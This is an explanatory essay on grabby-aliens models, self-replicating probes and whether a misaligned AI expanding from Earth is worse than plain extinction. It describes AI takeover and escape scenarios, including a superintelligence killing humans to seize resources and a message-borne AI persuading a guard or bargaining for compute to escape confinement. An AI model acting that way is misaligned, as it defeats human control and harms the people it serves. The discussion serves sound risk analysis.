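Let f be the share of Earth-like planets that produce an expanding civilisation, and N the number of such planets from which one could have reached us, 1.7 × 10¹⁶. If a fixed share of civilisations expand, and every order of magnitude of f was equally likely to begin with, the weight of each value is proportional to f × e^(−Nf), the same form as in Kipping's model. The median is f = (ln 2)/N, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Finnveden's fuller calculation gives almost the same median, 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. At that value, expanding civilisations are about as common as they can be without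 one probably having reached us already.

Finnveden then simulated civilisations spreading at 80 per cent of the speed of light. On average, other civilisations would hold 95 per cent of the reachable universe by the time probes from Earth got there. With f at its median value, they would hold 99.5 per cent.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook estimates the chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Under the self-indication assumption, it is below 0.1 per cent. Under the self-sampling assumption, where Cook treats us as a random civilisation among those that have not yet expanded, it is between 64 and 92 per cent, depending on how hard Cook assumes it is for intelligence to evolve.

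In one case that fits the evidence especially well, about 7,000 expanding civilisations start in each region the size of the observable universe. They spread at 80 per cent of light speed and already hold about 22 per cent of space. Light from the first one to become visible would most likely reach Earth in about 1.5 billion years. Probes from Earth would meet its probes sooner, in roughly a billion years, because both would be travelling towards each other. That agrees with Hanson's range, although the two models differ on whether other civilisations should be expected at all.

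Hanson and colleagues also reason as if we were a random civilisation, but they conclude that expanding civilisations exist. Cook reaches the opposite conclusion largely because of planets around small, long-lived stars. If these planets could support civilisations and nobody expanded, nearly all civilisations would be on them. Our own star is fairly short-lived, which is then evidence that planets around long-lived stars cannot support civilisations. But if they cannot, we did not arrive especially early, and no deadline set by expanding civilisations is needed to explain our timing.

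In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson replies that Cook's starting assumptions already favoured this answer. Cook assumed a median of about 10 billion years for the longest time any planet stays habitable, whereas Hanson says a typical planet lasts 5 trillion. When Cook tried a median of 500 billion years, the chance that we are alone fell from 85 to about 58 per cent. Hanson accepts that short-lived planets or few hard steps could explain why we appeared so early without a deadline. We could therefore settle much of the disagreement by finding out whether planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, can support complex life.

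### Whether the neighbours are machines

Hanson's model leaves open whether the expanding civilisations are living beings, machines that serve them or misaligned AIs. Hanson and colleagues think individual motives are mostly irrelevant because of selection at the frontier. Cook counts misaligned AIs among the possible expanders.

With n = 6, Hanson and colleagues calculate that there would have to be more than 10,000 young civilisations for every expanding one before we should expect even one other young civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy. They point out that optimists about our own future tend to expect a much smaller ratio, because they think we have a good chance of expanding. But if most expansions begin when an AI escapes its makers' control, a small ratio is bad news, because it would mean that young civilisations often lose control of their machines and that those machines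 often go on to fill space.

The argument from our own existence also depends on whether anyone conscious lives in the territory these civilisations take. In another version of the calculation, Cook includes the inhabitants of expanding civilisations among the observers we might have been. If such civilisations are common and crowded, it is surprising that we are not in one. With Cook's middle assumptions about evolution, including these inhabitants raises the chance that we are alone to 89 per cent.

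That reasoning fails if the expanding civilisations are machines with no experiences. The forum post *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* argues that most civilisations accidentally create a misaligned AI early in their history, which then eliminates conscious life and hoards the available energy. Most conscious beings would therefore live in young civilisations, as we do, even if machines eventually held every galaxy. It would not be surprising that we are outside the machines' territory, and our being there would not be evidence that probes from Earth would never meet other expanding civilisations.

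## What would happen to living worlds and civilisations the probes reach

In Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began to appear in 1963, self-copying machines left over from an ancient war try to destroy all life. In "The Great Silence" (1983), the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin treated this idea, now called the deadly probes or Berserker hypothesis, as a possible answer to the Fermi question. A misaligned superintelligence from Earth would more likely seek matter and energy than set out to kill, but its probes could be just as deadly to anyone living where they landed.

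### Machines that hunt civilisations

In *Xenology*, a popular version of his paper, Brin describes two ways the killing might start. A civilisation might let such machines loose by accident, or, in a variant by Gregory Benford, a paranoid species might fill the galaxy with self-replicating probes that listen for radio signals and attack whoever sends them. One such species would be enough. In a passage quoted in IFLScience's *The Berserker Hypothesis*, Brin imagines 100, 1,000 or 10,000 sane species sending out friendly probes for every one that arms its probes with bombs.

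Brin adds that we cannot recall broadcasts such as *I Love Lucy*, which first aired in 1951 and whose signal has now passed about 7,000 stars. If hunters had filled the galaxy, one would be in the Solar System and would have picked up our broadcasts within hours. Hunters waiting at other stars are harder to rule out, because one travelling at a tenth of light speed could have heard the 1951 signal and reached us by now only from within seven light-years. Our survival is therefore evidence mainly against hunters at every star, and whether it is evidence at all depends on the anthropic assumptions discussed earlier.

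*Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) used game theory to analyse the hypothesis that probes hunt down and destroy civilisations. According to *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin, 2018), Sandberg and Armstrong found this unlikely because we still exist and astronomers see no wars between probes. Turchin adds that such probes might be waiting for us to cross some threshold.

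In a very simple game of this kind, each civilisation that can launch probes can stay at home, expand openly or send out hunters. Self-copying hunters take little effort to send, so sending them is better than staying at home if a civilisation fears strangers more than it fears its own machines. Much the same condition applies to launching Ivliev's quiet probes. But open expansion also prevents rivals, by leaving them nowhere to arise, and it brings in the resources of every star. Once there is a hunter at each star, using the star as well takes little extra effort. Hunting alone makes sense only for a civilisation that wants nothing from the stars, or one that thinks visible engineering would attract an attack.

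If everyone reasoned in the second way, the galaxy could be full of hidden civilisations, each ready to destroy any that showed itself. In *Berserker Breakout*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that this could last a billion years. Whoever attacks a newcomer bears the whole burden and risks revealing its position, while all the others share the benefit, so each would prefer to leave the attack to somebody else. Hidden machines must also be able to copy themselves to replace worn-out ones, so a species that suddenly copied itself as fast as it could might produce more targets than its neighbours could destroy.

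Both of Hanson's arguments assume many rivals. An AI that filled the galaxy first could not leave the work of destroying rivals to others, and it could stop newcomers before they developed any industry. Destroying rivals is therefore a much more stable strategy for such an AI than for one of many competitors. But if it had an open-ended goal, it would also use the stars, so the sky would not look empty.

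### Worlds where nobody has evolved yet

Even if life is common, most living planets that the probes reached would probably have no civilisation. The Earth had life for more than three billion years before it had radio. Brin calls such planets "nursery worlds", and argues that settlers would stop intelligent species from evolving there just by occupying them. If the settlers died out or left, he thinks a new intelligent species might take some 65 million years to appear, about as long as ours did after the dinosaurs. That estimate applies only if complex animals survive and still have a planet to live on.

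A probe's arrival might not do any harm. Freitas's factory weighs 346,000 tonnes and sits on a moon, so a planet in the same system could go on as before while the factory built and launched its probes. The danger comes if the AI stays to use the star. A complete Dyson swarm inside a planet's orbit would end photosynthesis there by blocking its starlight. The surface might stay warm, because the collectors would release most of the energy they caught as infrared light, but plants cannot live on that. Microbes deep underground that feed on chemicals in the rock could survive until the machines took the planet apart.

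The number of future civilisations the AI would prevent depends on how often they arise. Suppose each galaxy would otherwise produce one every billion years for the next trillion years, a twentieth of the time the smallest stars can shine. An AI that took 100,000 galaxies, the smallest territory Hanson and colleagues expect, would prevent 100 million civilisations. One that took 30 million galaxies would prevent 30 billion. If only one galaxy in a million would ever produce a civilisation, an AI that took 100,000 galaxies would probably prevent none.

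Expansion could wipe out other civilisations or prevent them from arising without any intention to kill. Turchin reports a 2018 argument by Alexander Berezin that the first civilisation to expand will prevent all the others, and that since nobody has prevented us, we are probably the first. The first life on Earth may have kept a second kind from starting in the same way. Berezin's argument would apply to well-meaning settlers as well as to a misaligned AI, unless they deliberately left living planets alone. However, it goes too far in assuming one expansion for the whole universe, because others could begin beyond the first one's reach.

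### What probes might do with a young civilisation

A young civilisation could become a competitor, which gives an AI a reason to destroy it. The AI would also have to act on old information. If its front is 1,000 light-years from a planet and advancing at a sixtieth of light speed, the AI sees the planet as it was 1,000 years ago, and its probes will take another 60,000 years to arrive. People who had just invented farming when the light left could have their own superintelligence by then.

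The AI could strike before its probes arrive by launching faster projectiles. Turchin cites a calculation by Korhonen that a one-tonne projectile at 99 per cent of light speed would hit with the energy of 130 billion tonnes of TNT, about 20 times that of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. A Dyson swarm like Armstrong and Sandberg's could supply the launch energy in about nine millionths of a second. But Korhonen also points out that by the time of impact, the attacker's information would be out of date by at least twice the time light takes to cover the distance, or 2,000 years for a planet 1,000 light-years away. The survivors of a failed attack might already have colonies elsewhere.

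An indifferent AI would use the inhabitants' planet when it needed the material, without any hostility to them. Sable's probes do this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The inhabitants might have some time to respond, since even the swarm at Mercury takes 31 years to build. During those years, a society like ours would face an industry that grew several hundredfold every five years.

An AI that expects to meet other superintelligences would also have reason to study a young civilisation, because it could learn what kinds of beings build superintelligences and what goals the results tend to have. Brin mentions Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris's suggestion that older societies would avoid contacting younger ones, because contact would spoil them as a source of new ideas. But curiosity would protect the inhabitants only while the AI had more to learn from them alive. The AI in *AI 2027*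 keeps brain scans and genomes of humans after killing nearly all of them.

A watcher might also be patient because it is waiting for the universe to cool. In Wiblin and Harris's interview *Where are the aliens?* (2018), Sandberg suggests that a civilisation doing this would leave outposts behind to guard its resources. We would not notice the outposts until we broke their owners' rules, and breaking them might get us destroyed. An AI could keep watch in the same way without waiting for the universe to cool.

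An AI would give up even less by sparing aliens than by sparing humans. It starts on Earth and needs somewhere to put its first factories, whereas a young civilisation elsewhere occupies one planetary system among hundreds of billions. If the Milky Way contained 1,000 young civilisations, an AI could leave each of them its entire system and lose no more than a hundred-millionth of the galaxy's stars. A very slight preference for their survival would therefore be enough for the AI to spare them.

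An AI with no such preference might still spare them in the hope that someone stronger would spare it. Turchin connects this to functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. This could give an AI a reason to spare the weak, but only if it thinks it could one day be the weaker party and that the stronger one would reason as it does.

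The AI could spare a civilisation but prevent it from building a superintelligence or sending out ships. Brin doubts that such a quarantine could last if the galaxy had many owners, because stars change neighbours as they orbit the galactic centre. A planet with protective neighbours today might be close to less scrupulous ones in ten million years. This problem would not arise if copies of one AI held the whole galaxy and all kept to the quarantine. However, competition at the frontier, as Hanson describes it, would favour copies that broke it.

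### Where two expansions meet

A civilisation that had spread over many galaxies would be much harder to destroy or confine. By the time its machines met probes from Earth, probably after hundreds of millions of years, both sides might be using technology close to the physical limits, so neither could count on better weapons. The side that reached a star first would have the advantage there, because it could draw on the star's power while the newcomer had only what it had carried.

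A head start of a few decades could be enough for one side to build its industry at a star before the other arrives. Suppose two fronts approach each other, each at half the speed of light, and whoever reaches a star first needs 31 years to build a swarm. The stars where neither side could finish before the other arrived would lie in a strip about 16 light-years wide. The two territories would be hundreds of millions of light-years across, so the strip would miss nearly every galaxy, and everywhere outside it one side would have finished its swarm before the other arrived.

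An attacker also has to stop if it wants to take anything, and braking takes a lot of fuel. With fission engines, Armstrong and Sandberg's design needs a 35-tonne probe to deliver a 30-gram replicator. Projectiles do not need to brake. A planet would be an easy target for them, but a Dyson swarm consists of separate collectors, and a projectile would pass straight through one. Turchin adds focused radiation and artificial supernovas as possible weapons. Weapons that could wreck a whole system might leave its star or planets less useful to the winner.

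Two superintelligences might therefore prefer a bargain. Suppose that a war would destroy a share d of the resources in dispute, and that the first side has a chance p of winning what is left. Fighting gives it p(1 − d) on average and gives the other side (1 − p)(1 − d). Both do better without a war if the first side receives any share between

p(1 − d) and p(1 − d) + d.

If the sides are evenly matched and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, any division between 40:60 and 60:40 is better for both than fighting. The more destructive the war, the wider the range of acceptable deals.

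The calculation assumes that the two sides roughly agree about who would win, that each can trust the other to keep the deal, and that neither minds taking a gamble. Trust would be difficult if either could secretly build up its forces. Instructions from home might take a billion years to arrive, so the machines at the border would have to know in advance which terms to accept. Copies with the same goals could do this, but any whose goals had changed might break agreements the others had made.

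A fixed border would need less negotiation. Each side would keep what it had reached first, as Hanson's model assumes, and would attack only if the other crossed the border. The two sides could still trade. For example, a civilisation that cared about young societies might give an AI some of its galaxies if the AI left those societies alone.

The ending of Yudkowsky and Soares's story has a border of this kind. As SuperSummary recounts it, distant aliens who have built superintelligences that share their values survive, but a wall of galaxies taken by the AI from Earth blocks their expansion. They look at what those galaxies could have been and wish that humans had never existed. Their good intentions would not help them get through, because the AI would have had the energy of the stars in most of its territory for millions of years, and Turchin points out that a first wave of probes uses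 up the resources that a second would need to copy itself.

An expanding civilisation might also try to keep others from claiming space ahead of it. *Hidden universal expansion*, a post about "stopping runaways", suggests that a civilisation might hide its expansion for a time. Hiding would help a slow front most, since a fast one arrives soon after the light that reveals it. If a visible front moved at half the speed of light, a civilisation 100 million light-years away would have about 100 million years after seeing it to launch its own probes in the other direction.

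### Whether anyone could stop the probes

Once an AI had launched its probes, humans probably could not catch them. Another AI or an alien civilisation might send probes to hunt them, and copying errors could also produce probes that prey on the others. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) describes how a large enough error could create probes that no longer recognise the originals as their own kind and instead consume them as raw material.

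Biologists model predators and prey with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. If N is the number of ordinary probes and P the number of hunters, then

dN/dt = aN − bNP

dP/dt = eNP − mP.

Ordinary probes, numbering N, multiply at rate a, and hunters, numbering P, destroy them at a rate that depends on b and on how often the two meet. The hunters multiply by consuming ordinary probes, at a rate set by e, and break down at rate m. Both populations hold steady when N = m/e and P = a/b. If the hunters consume too many ordinary probes, they run short of material and their numbers fall, which lets the ordinary probes recover.

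In 2019 Duncan Forgan applied equations of this kind to probes moving through a network of stars. Depending on the inputs, the populations either stabilised or rose and fell in cycles, but large numbers of ordinary probes generally survived. The 2022 paper disputes some of Forgan's assumptions, but its own model leads to the same conclusion, that predators cannot explain the absence of probes here.

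Forgan's result applies best to hunters that appear by accident. If a civilisation designed the hunters, they would not have to live off their prey. They could build copies from asteroids, as ordinary probes do, and keep searching after most of the prey had gone. Fighting them would resemble a war between two expanding civilisations more than a predator-prey relationship.

Even purpose-built hunters would have to catch up with the original probes. Wiley points out that the original probes spread in every direction at top speed, so hunters that start later and make the same stops always occupy a smaller region. Hunters could close the gap by stopping less often. A hunter that travelled at a tenth of light speed without stopping would catch a front advancing at a sixtieth of light speed in a fifth of the length of its delay in starting. If it left 1,000 years late, it would catch up after 200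 years, when the probes would have reached about 130 stars. If it left 100,000 years late, it would take 20,000 years, and the probes would have reached tens of millions of stars. Each hunter would also catch the front in only one direction, and clearing the region behind the front would require a hunter for nearly every star.

The first mover's lead has limits, however. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that one hostile probe could destroy even a galactic civilisation by copying itself and building giant lasers to attack planets. The probe would need a star where it could work unnoticed. An AI that had skipped many stars to expand quickly would be vulnerable until later copies filled the gaps. A civilisation that already controlled all the stars around it would have the first mover's advantage over probes from Earth, and a good chance of stopping them.

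### Signals that outrun the probes

An AI could also try to spread by radio. Turchin describes a message that begins with a beacon to attract attention and a series of pictures that teach a language. It continues with bait, such as advanced technology, along with a blueprint for a computer and a program to run on it. The program is an AI that takes over the recipients' planet and uses it to send the message onwards. Turchin expects messages of this kind to outnumber all others, as spam outnumbers other email.

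Signals would arrive sooner than probes and reach further. Light leaving now can cover 16.5 billion light-years, against 4.0 billion for Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest probes, so a signal could in principle reach about 70 times the volume those probes could, though only about twice the volume of their fastest. But a signal works only if someone receives it and follows its instructions. Turchin thinks a civilisation is vulnerable only between building computers and building its own superintelligence, a period he puts at the first half of this century for humanity. A transmitter might have to run for millions of years to reach a civilisation during such a short period.

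Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody could make a complex message completely safe. Even unpacking compressed data means running instructions from the sender. As an example of extreme caution, they imagine confining the message to a computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs beside it. An AI on that computer could still offer a cure for cancer in exchange for a little more computing power, or appeal to a guard whose daughter was dying. If it had a 1 per cent chance of escaping each year, its chance of escaping within a century would be 63 per cent. They still think the overall risk is very small and the possible benefits large, and they encourage people to read any message that arrives.

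In 2025 some people worried about AI proposed sending a warning into space while humans still control the transmitters. It would tell any listeners that Earth might soon produce a dangerous superintelligence, and that they should not run or build anything based on messages from Earth until they had checked who was in charge here. A warning sent five years before an AI took over would reach the Andromeda galaxy at least five years before any hostile signal from the AI, and more than 600,000 years before probes travelling at 80 per cent of light speed.

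Critics replied that the distances are too great, the energy required is too large and nobody knows where to aim. Within its beam, the former Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico was as bright as a transmitter sending 20 trillion watts in all directions. Receiving one bit per second from it in Andromeda would take a dish about 130 kilometres wide, even with almost no background noise. A civilisation with a Dyson swarm could easily build one, but it would probably already know about dangerous AI. The beam would also miss most of the galaxy, covering a patch only about 1,500 light-years across.

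The proposal's supporters also hope to influence the AI on Earth. If the AI thought a warning had made other civilisations harder to infect, it would expect to gain less from taking over and might be a little less willing to risk trying. The senders could also use the warning to ask listeners to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, which would give the AI a reason to keep humans alive. Light takes five million years to travel to Andromeda and back, so the AI would have to wait that long for any reply from there. By Ord's figures, a delay of that length would lose it only about 0.1 per cent of the reachable galaxies, so it could spare humans until the reply was due and still take nearly everything else.

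## Whether other civilisations would use the space if Earth's AI did not

An AI that spread from Earth would keep other expanding civilisations out of every galaxy it reached first. The aliens at the end of Yudkowsky and Soares's story regret this. The size of the loss depends on how many of those galaxies other civilisations would eventually have colonised, and on what they and the AI would each do with them. Maxime Riché tries to estimate both in a series of online posts, *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché, 2025).

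### Riché's two hypotheses

Riché's "civ-saturation hypothesis" is that other civilisations would eventually take most of the resources that an expansion from Earth would have taken. His "civ-similarity hypothesis" is that they would create about as much value from a galaxy as whatever expands from Earth would. Riché calls the combination "existence neutrality" because, if both hypotheses are true, it makes little difference to the universe as a whole whether anything ever leaves Earth. He is writing for people who judge value impartially, regardless of whether humans produced it.

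The case for similarity starts from our near-total ignorance of how a civilisation's origins affect what it does billions of years later. Riché therefore assumes that ours is typical until there is strong evidence that it is not.

*The Convergent Path to the Stars*, the sixth post in the series, adds that competition narrows the range of civilisations that matter. Life based on carbon and water probably reaches space sooner and more often than other kinds. One species then dominates its planet, the richest and most inventive societies dominate the species, and a few companies dominate the technology. Perhaps ten people, or ten thousand, shape the AI that expands into space. If similar traits win these contests everywhere, the winners on different planets should resemble one another more than randomly chosen aliens would.

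The post leaves out the arguments on the other side. An obvious one is that these contests reward abilities, such as learning from others and building industry, and two societies with the same abilities could still disagree about whether a machine's suffering matters. Riché guesses that other civilisations would produce 95 to 99 per cent as much value per unit of resources as an expansion from Earth, but his 80 per cent confidence range is from a quarter to twice as much. He uses a value of 90 per cent in his calculations.

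### Where the 84 per cent comes from

To estimate how much others would take, Riché uses Finnveden's and Cook's models of how common expanding civilisations are. The fifth post, *Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, sets out a weighted average that amounts to

share recovered = 1 − ∫P(D)W(D)L(D)dD ÷ ∫P(D)W(D)dD.

D is the density of expanding civilisations, and P(D) is the probability of each density. L(D) is the share of Earth's potential territory that nobody else would take if nothing expanded from here. It is close to 1 if we are nearly alone and close to 0 if the universe is crowded. W(D) is the weight we give a universe of each density when making a decision, which depends on a disputed question in decision theory.

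According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the action that would be the best news about the world if you learned that you had chosen it. According to its main rival, causal decision theory, only the action's effects matter.

The two theories give different answers if the universe is big enough to contain exact copies of us, living on planets like ours and also seeing no sign of other civilisations. The copies make the same choices we do, so on the evidential theory we should count the territory their descendants take as well as the territory ours take. There are more copies in universes where civilisations are common, so those universes get most of the weight.

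A simple case with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose two universes are equally likely:

- In the empty one, there is a single copy of us. Its descendants would take their whole reachable region, and nobody else would take any of it.
- In the crowded one, there are 1,000 copies. The descendants of each would take 5 per cent of their region, and others would take 90 per cent of that territory if they didn't.

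The average share recovered is 88 per cent if we count the territory of every copy, because the crowded universe then has 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 times the weight of the empty one. The average falls to 4 per cent if we count only our own territory, which gives the crowded universe a twentieth of the weight of the empty one.

Riché's result for Cook's model implies that if Earth's AI did not expand, other civilisations would claim about 84 per cent of the space it would have taken, and the rest would go unclaimed. He got this result by measuring areas on a published chart. Finnveden's model, which Riché treats as the cautious one, gives 64 per cent.

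Under causal decision theory, Riché puts the recovered share at no more than 50 per cent with Cook's model and 1 per cent with Finnveden's. He concludes that a causal decision theorist can probably ignore the hypothesis. The self-indication assumption, which also favours crowded universes, gives 90 per cent with Cook's model. The 84 per cent is therefore an average for making decisions, not a forecast of what will happen to the galaxies around us, and it is high mostly because of the weighting.

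Riché thinks that people undecided between the two theories should in practice follow the evidential one, because the stakes are far higher under it. He admits that the argument isn't fully rigorous. The same reasoning would support following almost any theory that implied large enough stakes. The argument also requires the copies to exist, and there would be none in a finite universe whose starting conditions can vary continuously.

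Other civilisations might arrive up to 40 billion years later than an expansion from Earth would have. Stars like the Sun last only about 10 billion years, so some resources could be lost in the meantime. Riché guesses that there is a 30 per cent chance that these losses matter, and that if they do, they would amount to about 20 per cent of the resources. This lowers the estimate from 84 per cent to about 79 per cent.

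Another technological species could evolve on Earth during the one to two billion years that the planet may remain habitable. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts this. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), an online written discussion that March, he said that evolution probably does not tend towards cultures that accumulate technology as ours has.

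### Plain extinction compared with misaligned expansion

If Riché is right, how humanity ends matters a great deal, because a war or pandemic that killed everyone and left no successor would leave the galaxies to other civilisations, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone and then take the galaxies as well. *What are the strategic implications if aliens and Earth*, a forum discussion of Riché's assumptions, includes the reply that a takeover by such an AI would be "much worse" than a nuclear war that wiped us out. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues instead that the possibility of others filling the space is a reason to keep humans alive, since aliens or an uncontrolled AI might do worse with it than humans would.

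The comparison is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose an expansion from Earth would take a million galaxies, and others would recover 84 per cent of them if it never happened. Let a galaxy be worth 100 under a human-led expansion, 90 under aliens and nothing under a misaligned AI. Then:

- human-led expansion is worth 1,000,000 × 100 = 100 million;
- plain extinction is worth 840,000 × 90 = 75.6 million;
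- misaligned expansion is worth nothing.

Plain extinction loses about a quarter of the value, and misaligned expansion loses all of it. More generally, if s is the share that others recover, a the value of a galaxy to which aliens have expanded and m its value under the misaligned AI, misaligned expansion is worse than plain extinction whenever

m < s × a.

The table gives totals, in millions, for different inputs. The 25 is AI researcher Paul Christiano's rough guess at what a misaligned AI's galaxies might be worth. Human-led expansion is worth 100 million in every row.

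| Share others recover | Value per galaxy, aliens | Value per galaxy, misaligned AI | Plain extinction | Misaligned expansion | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 90 | 0 | 75.6 | 0 | misaligned expansion |
| 84% | 90 | 25 | 75.6 | 25 | misaligned expansion |
| 64% | 90 | 25 | 57.6 | 25 | misaligned expansion |
| 1% | 90 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | misaligned expansion, barely |
| 1% | 90 | 25 | 0.9 | 25 | plain extinction |
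| 84% | 20 | 25 | 16.8 | 25 | plain extinction |

Colonisation by a misaligned AI is better than leaving the space to others if hardly any other civilisations would come, or if the AI would use a galaxy nearly as well as they would, or better. But if the AI would produce nothing of value, even a small chance that a decent civilisation would use the space makes colonisation by the AI worse.

Giving the aliens a value of 90 assumes that they usually keep control of their own AIs. Riché's similarity hypothesis does not imply this, because the averages it compares both include civilisations that fail. In his pessimistic scenario for Earth, humans have a 1 per cent chance of aligning their AI and half of all misaligned AIs expand, so only about one expansion in fifty follows its makers' values. If the same is true of aliens and misaligned AIs produce nothing, plain extinction is worth 1.5 million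 instead of 75.6 million. A misaligned AI from Earth then has to produce only about 9 per galaxy to be better than extinction, because most of the alternative owners would also be misaligned AIs. People who are very pessimistic about humans aligning AI therefore have less reason to hope that aliens would use the space well, unless they think humans are unusually bad at alignment.

These totals exclude the Earth, where everyone dies in both cases. Riché considers only the far future, and estimates that preventing extinction from causes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics has about a quarter of the value it would have if no other civilisation could use the space.

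He also favours a "Plan B" for AI safety, in which developers would train early AIs to prefer not to colonise space, making a misaligned AI less likely to expand. They could remove the preference later if they found that they could control the AI. As with any goal, the training might not work, and the preference would have to survive every later redesign. The argument also implies that an AI strong enough to kill its makers but too weak to survive without them would do less harm to the universe than a more capable one, so measures that stop only the weaker kind would be less useful than they seem.

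### Objections from the 2025 symposium

At the symposium, Riché asked for the best arguments against his hypotheses. Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, found the saturation hypothesis plausible if any other civilisation is within reach, but he did not find the similarity hypothesis plausible. He said that he can influence what humans do with the future but not what aliens do, and that he thinks the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché replied that the similarity hypothesis is about the average value of an expansion, not about who can influence it.

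An expansion from Earth might be no better on average than an alien one, but it would still be the only one our efforts could improve. John's objection is therefore a reason to work on making a human future better, which Riché also recommends.

John then asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much like letting other civilisations take over. Riché said it would not, because a typical alien civilisation still has some chance of building an AI with good values, whereas Earth has already lost that chance if its AI is misaligned.

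The philosopher William MacAskill was sympathetic to the idea that we are typical, but thought it hard to combine with the belief that we can change the future. Suppose an expansion from Earth is worth 100 as things stand, and humanity could raise that to 150 or lower it to 50. An alien civilisation's expansion cannot be worth the same as ours in all three cases. He would instead ask whether we are doing better or worse than a civilisation picked at random, and he thought we could be doing quite a lot better or worse.

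Riché replied that this is not a serious problem while the differences are tiny, say under 1 per cent, as they may be when we are so unsure of the effects of our actions. He accepted that the differences could become large for people choosing the moral values of the first superintelligence. That is a large concession, because those values are what distinguish a human-led expansion from a misaligned one.

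MacAskill also doubted that the argument could reduce the value of preventing extinction by more than a factor of ten, and Riché agreed. His own figures imply a factor of about four.

In a separate exchange at the symposium, MacAskill questioned all sums of this kind, which treat a million galaxies as a million times as valuable as one. He described a flourishing society that never leaves the Solar System and lasts five billion years. If value simply adds up, and about 10²² stars are within reach, this society would achieve less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. He finds that hard to believe, though he says the alternatives have serious problems too. If value instead levels off as a civilisation grows, losing a million galaxies to a machine matters much less, provided that somebody is flourishing somewhere.

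MacAskill pointed out to the independent researcher Michael St Jules that leaving resources for distant aliens would benefit particular individuals, because the same aliens will exist whatever we do today. It is hard to say the same of future humans, since almost anything we do changes which humans are born later.

### Why Soares and Bensinger expect a wasteland

Before he and Yudkowsky published their book, Nate Soares described his view of these outcomes in an essay that Rob Bensinger helped write. He expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone and then fill its share of the universe with something worthless, "a wasteland of molecular squiggles". He would like the future to contain digital minds and aliens whose ideas of a good life are very different from ours, and says he isn't objecting to machines or strange values.

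Soares thinks even strange aliens would probably have more in common with us than an AI built with today's methods would. Our ancestors evolved in groups where success depended on more than close relatives, and they could not calculate the exact advantage of every kindness. He suspects this is how people came to care about so many others. Some aliens may have a similar history. An AI is under different pressures because developers train it to do well at chosen tasks, so he expects its goals to overlap much less with ours.

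Soares also doubts that the machines would have any experiences. He imagines a time machine that tries random actions and resets the universe unless it ends up full of paperclips. The surviving history would contain factories, defences and von Neumann probes, even though the time machine never thought. He uses this example to show that achieving complicated goals does not require a mind. He regards human consciousness as a side effect of our particular evolutionary history. He thinks that if someone built hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, there is about a 90 per cent chance that fewer than 1 per cent would be conscious.

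He thinks a civilisation that had solved its own alignment problem would do much better. He guesses that about a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He is unsure whether many of the survivors would be conscious, but he thinks that giving the universe to a randomly chosen alien species, to use as it would want on reflection, would be far better than leaving it empty.

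Even so, he disagrees sharply with the similarity hypothesis. He ranks the outcomes in this order, and suspects a large drop in value at each step:

1. humans with an aligned superintelligence;
2. humans who never build one;
3. a random alien species;
4. a random misaligned AI.

Suppose each drop is tenfold, so that a galaxy is worth 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively. If others recover 84 per cent and a third of them are misaligned AIs, plain extinction is worth about 0.6 million and misaligned expansion 0.1 million. Misaligned expansion is still worse, but either outcome loses more than 99 per cent of the value a human-led expansion could achieve.

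This changes which risks are worth taking. Counting only distant galaxies, building a superintelligence would be better than plain extinction if its chance of being aligned were above about 0.5 per cent with these values, or about 76 per cent with the values in the first row of the table. Soares therefore warns against destroying ourselves in the hope that aliens will make good use of the space.

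He also argues that if the nearest aliens are 500 million light-years away, our extinction would waste all the stellar fuel in a region that large around us. This seems too strong. Alien probes travelling at half the speed of light would cross that distance in a billion years, about a tenth of the life of a star like the Sun, and most of the fuel would still be there.

### Whether the machines could be good successors

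In 2018 Christiano asked which unaligned AIs we should be happy to hand the universe to. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must achieve at least 90 per cent of the value of an aligned AI. If plain extinction is worth 75.6 per cent of that value because other civilisations use the space, the threshold rises to about 98 per cent.

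Christiano distinguished between an AI whose experiences matter and one whose choices produce good results. We should not mistreat a conscious AI, but that does not mean we should welcome whatever it decides to do with the galaxies. People who imagine AIs as humanity's children tend to expect them to create their own kind of art. Christiano thought it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of its own version of profit. He also worried that companies would build AIs that were very good at seeming sympathetic, and that anyone who doubted them would look heartless.

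Christiano still thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. His main example was a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation, to which we hand control when it is slightly less advanced than us. If evolution gave it much the same chances as it gave us, it is hard to say why its future should be worth less than ours. We could also hand over control only if tests showed that its members would do the same for another civilisation. Christiano admitted that this was a hopelessly difficult way to build an AI. The example shows that an AI need not share human goals to be valuable, but today's developers build AIs quite differently.

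Pressed for a number, he guessed that the prospect of good successors recovers about a quarter of the value we would otherwise lose by building an unaligned AI, but said further thought could lower this to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. That range includes 75.6 per cent, the point at which the order of the two disasters reverses. He preferred an aligned AI in any case, because it would leave people free to change their minds later.

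*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a later response to Christiano, suggests that low estimates of this value often come from picturing every unaligned AI as a machine that makes paperclips. Supporters of this view add that AIs might be more conscious than humans, and that few humans try to create as much well-being as possible.

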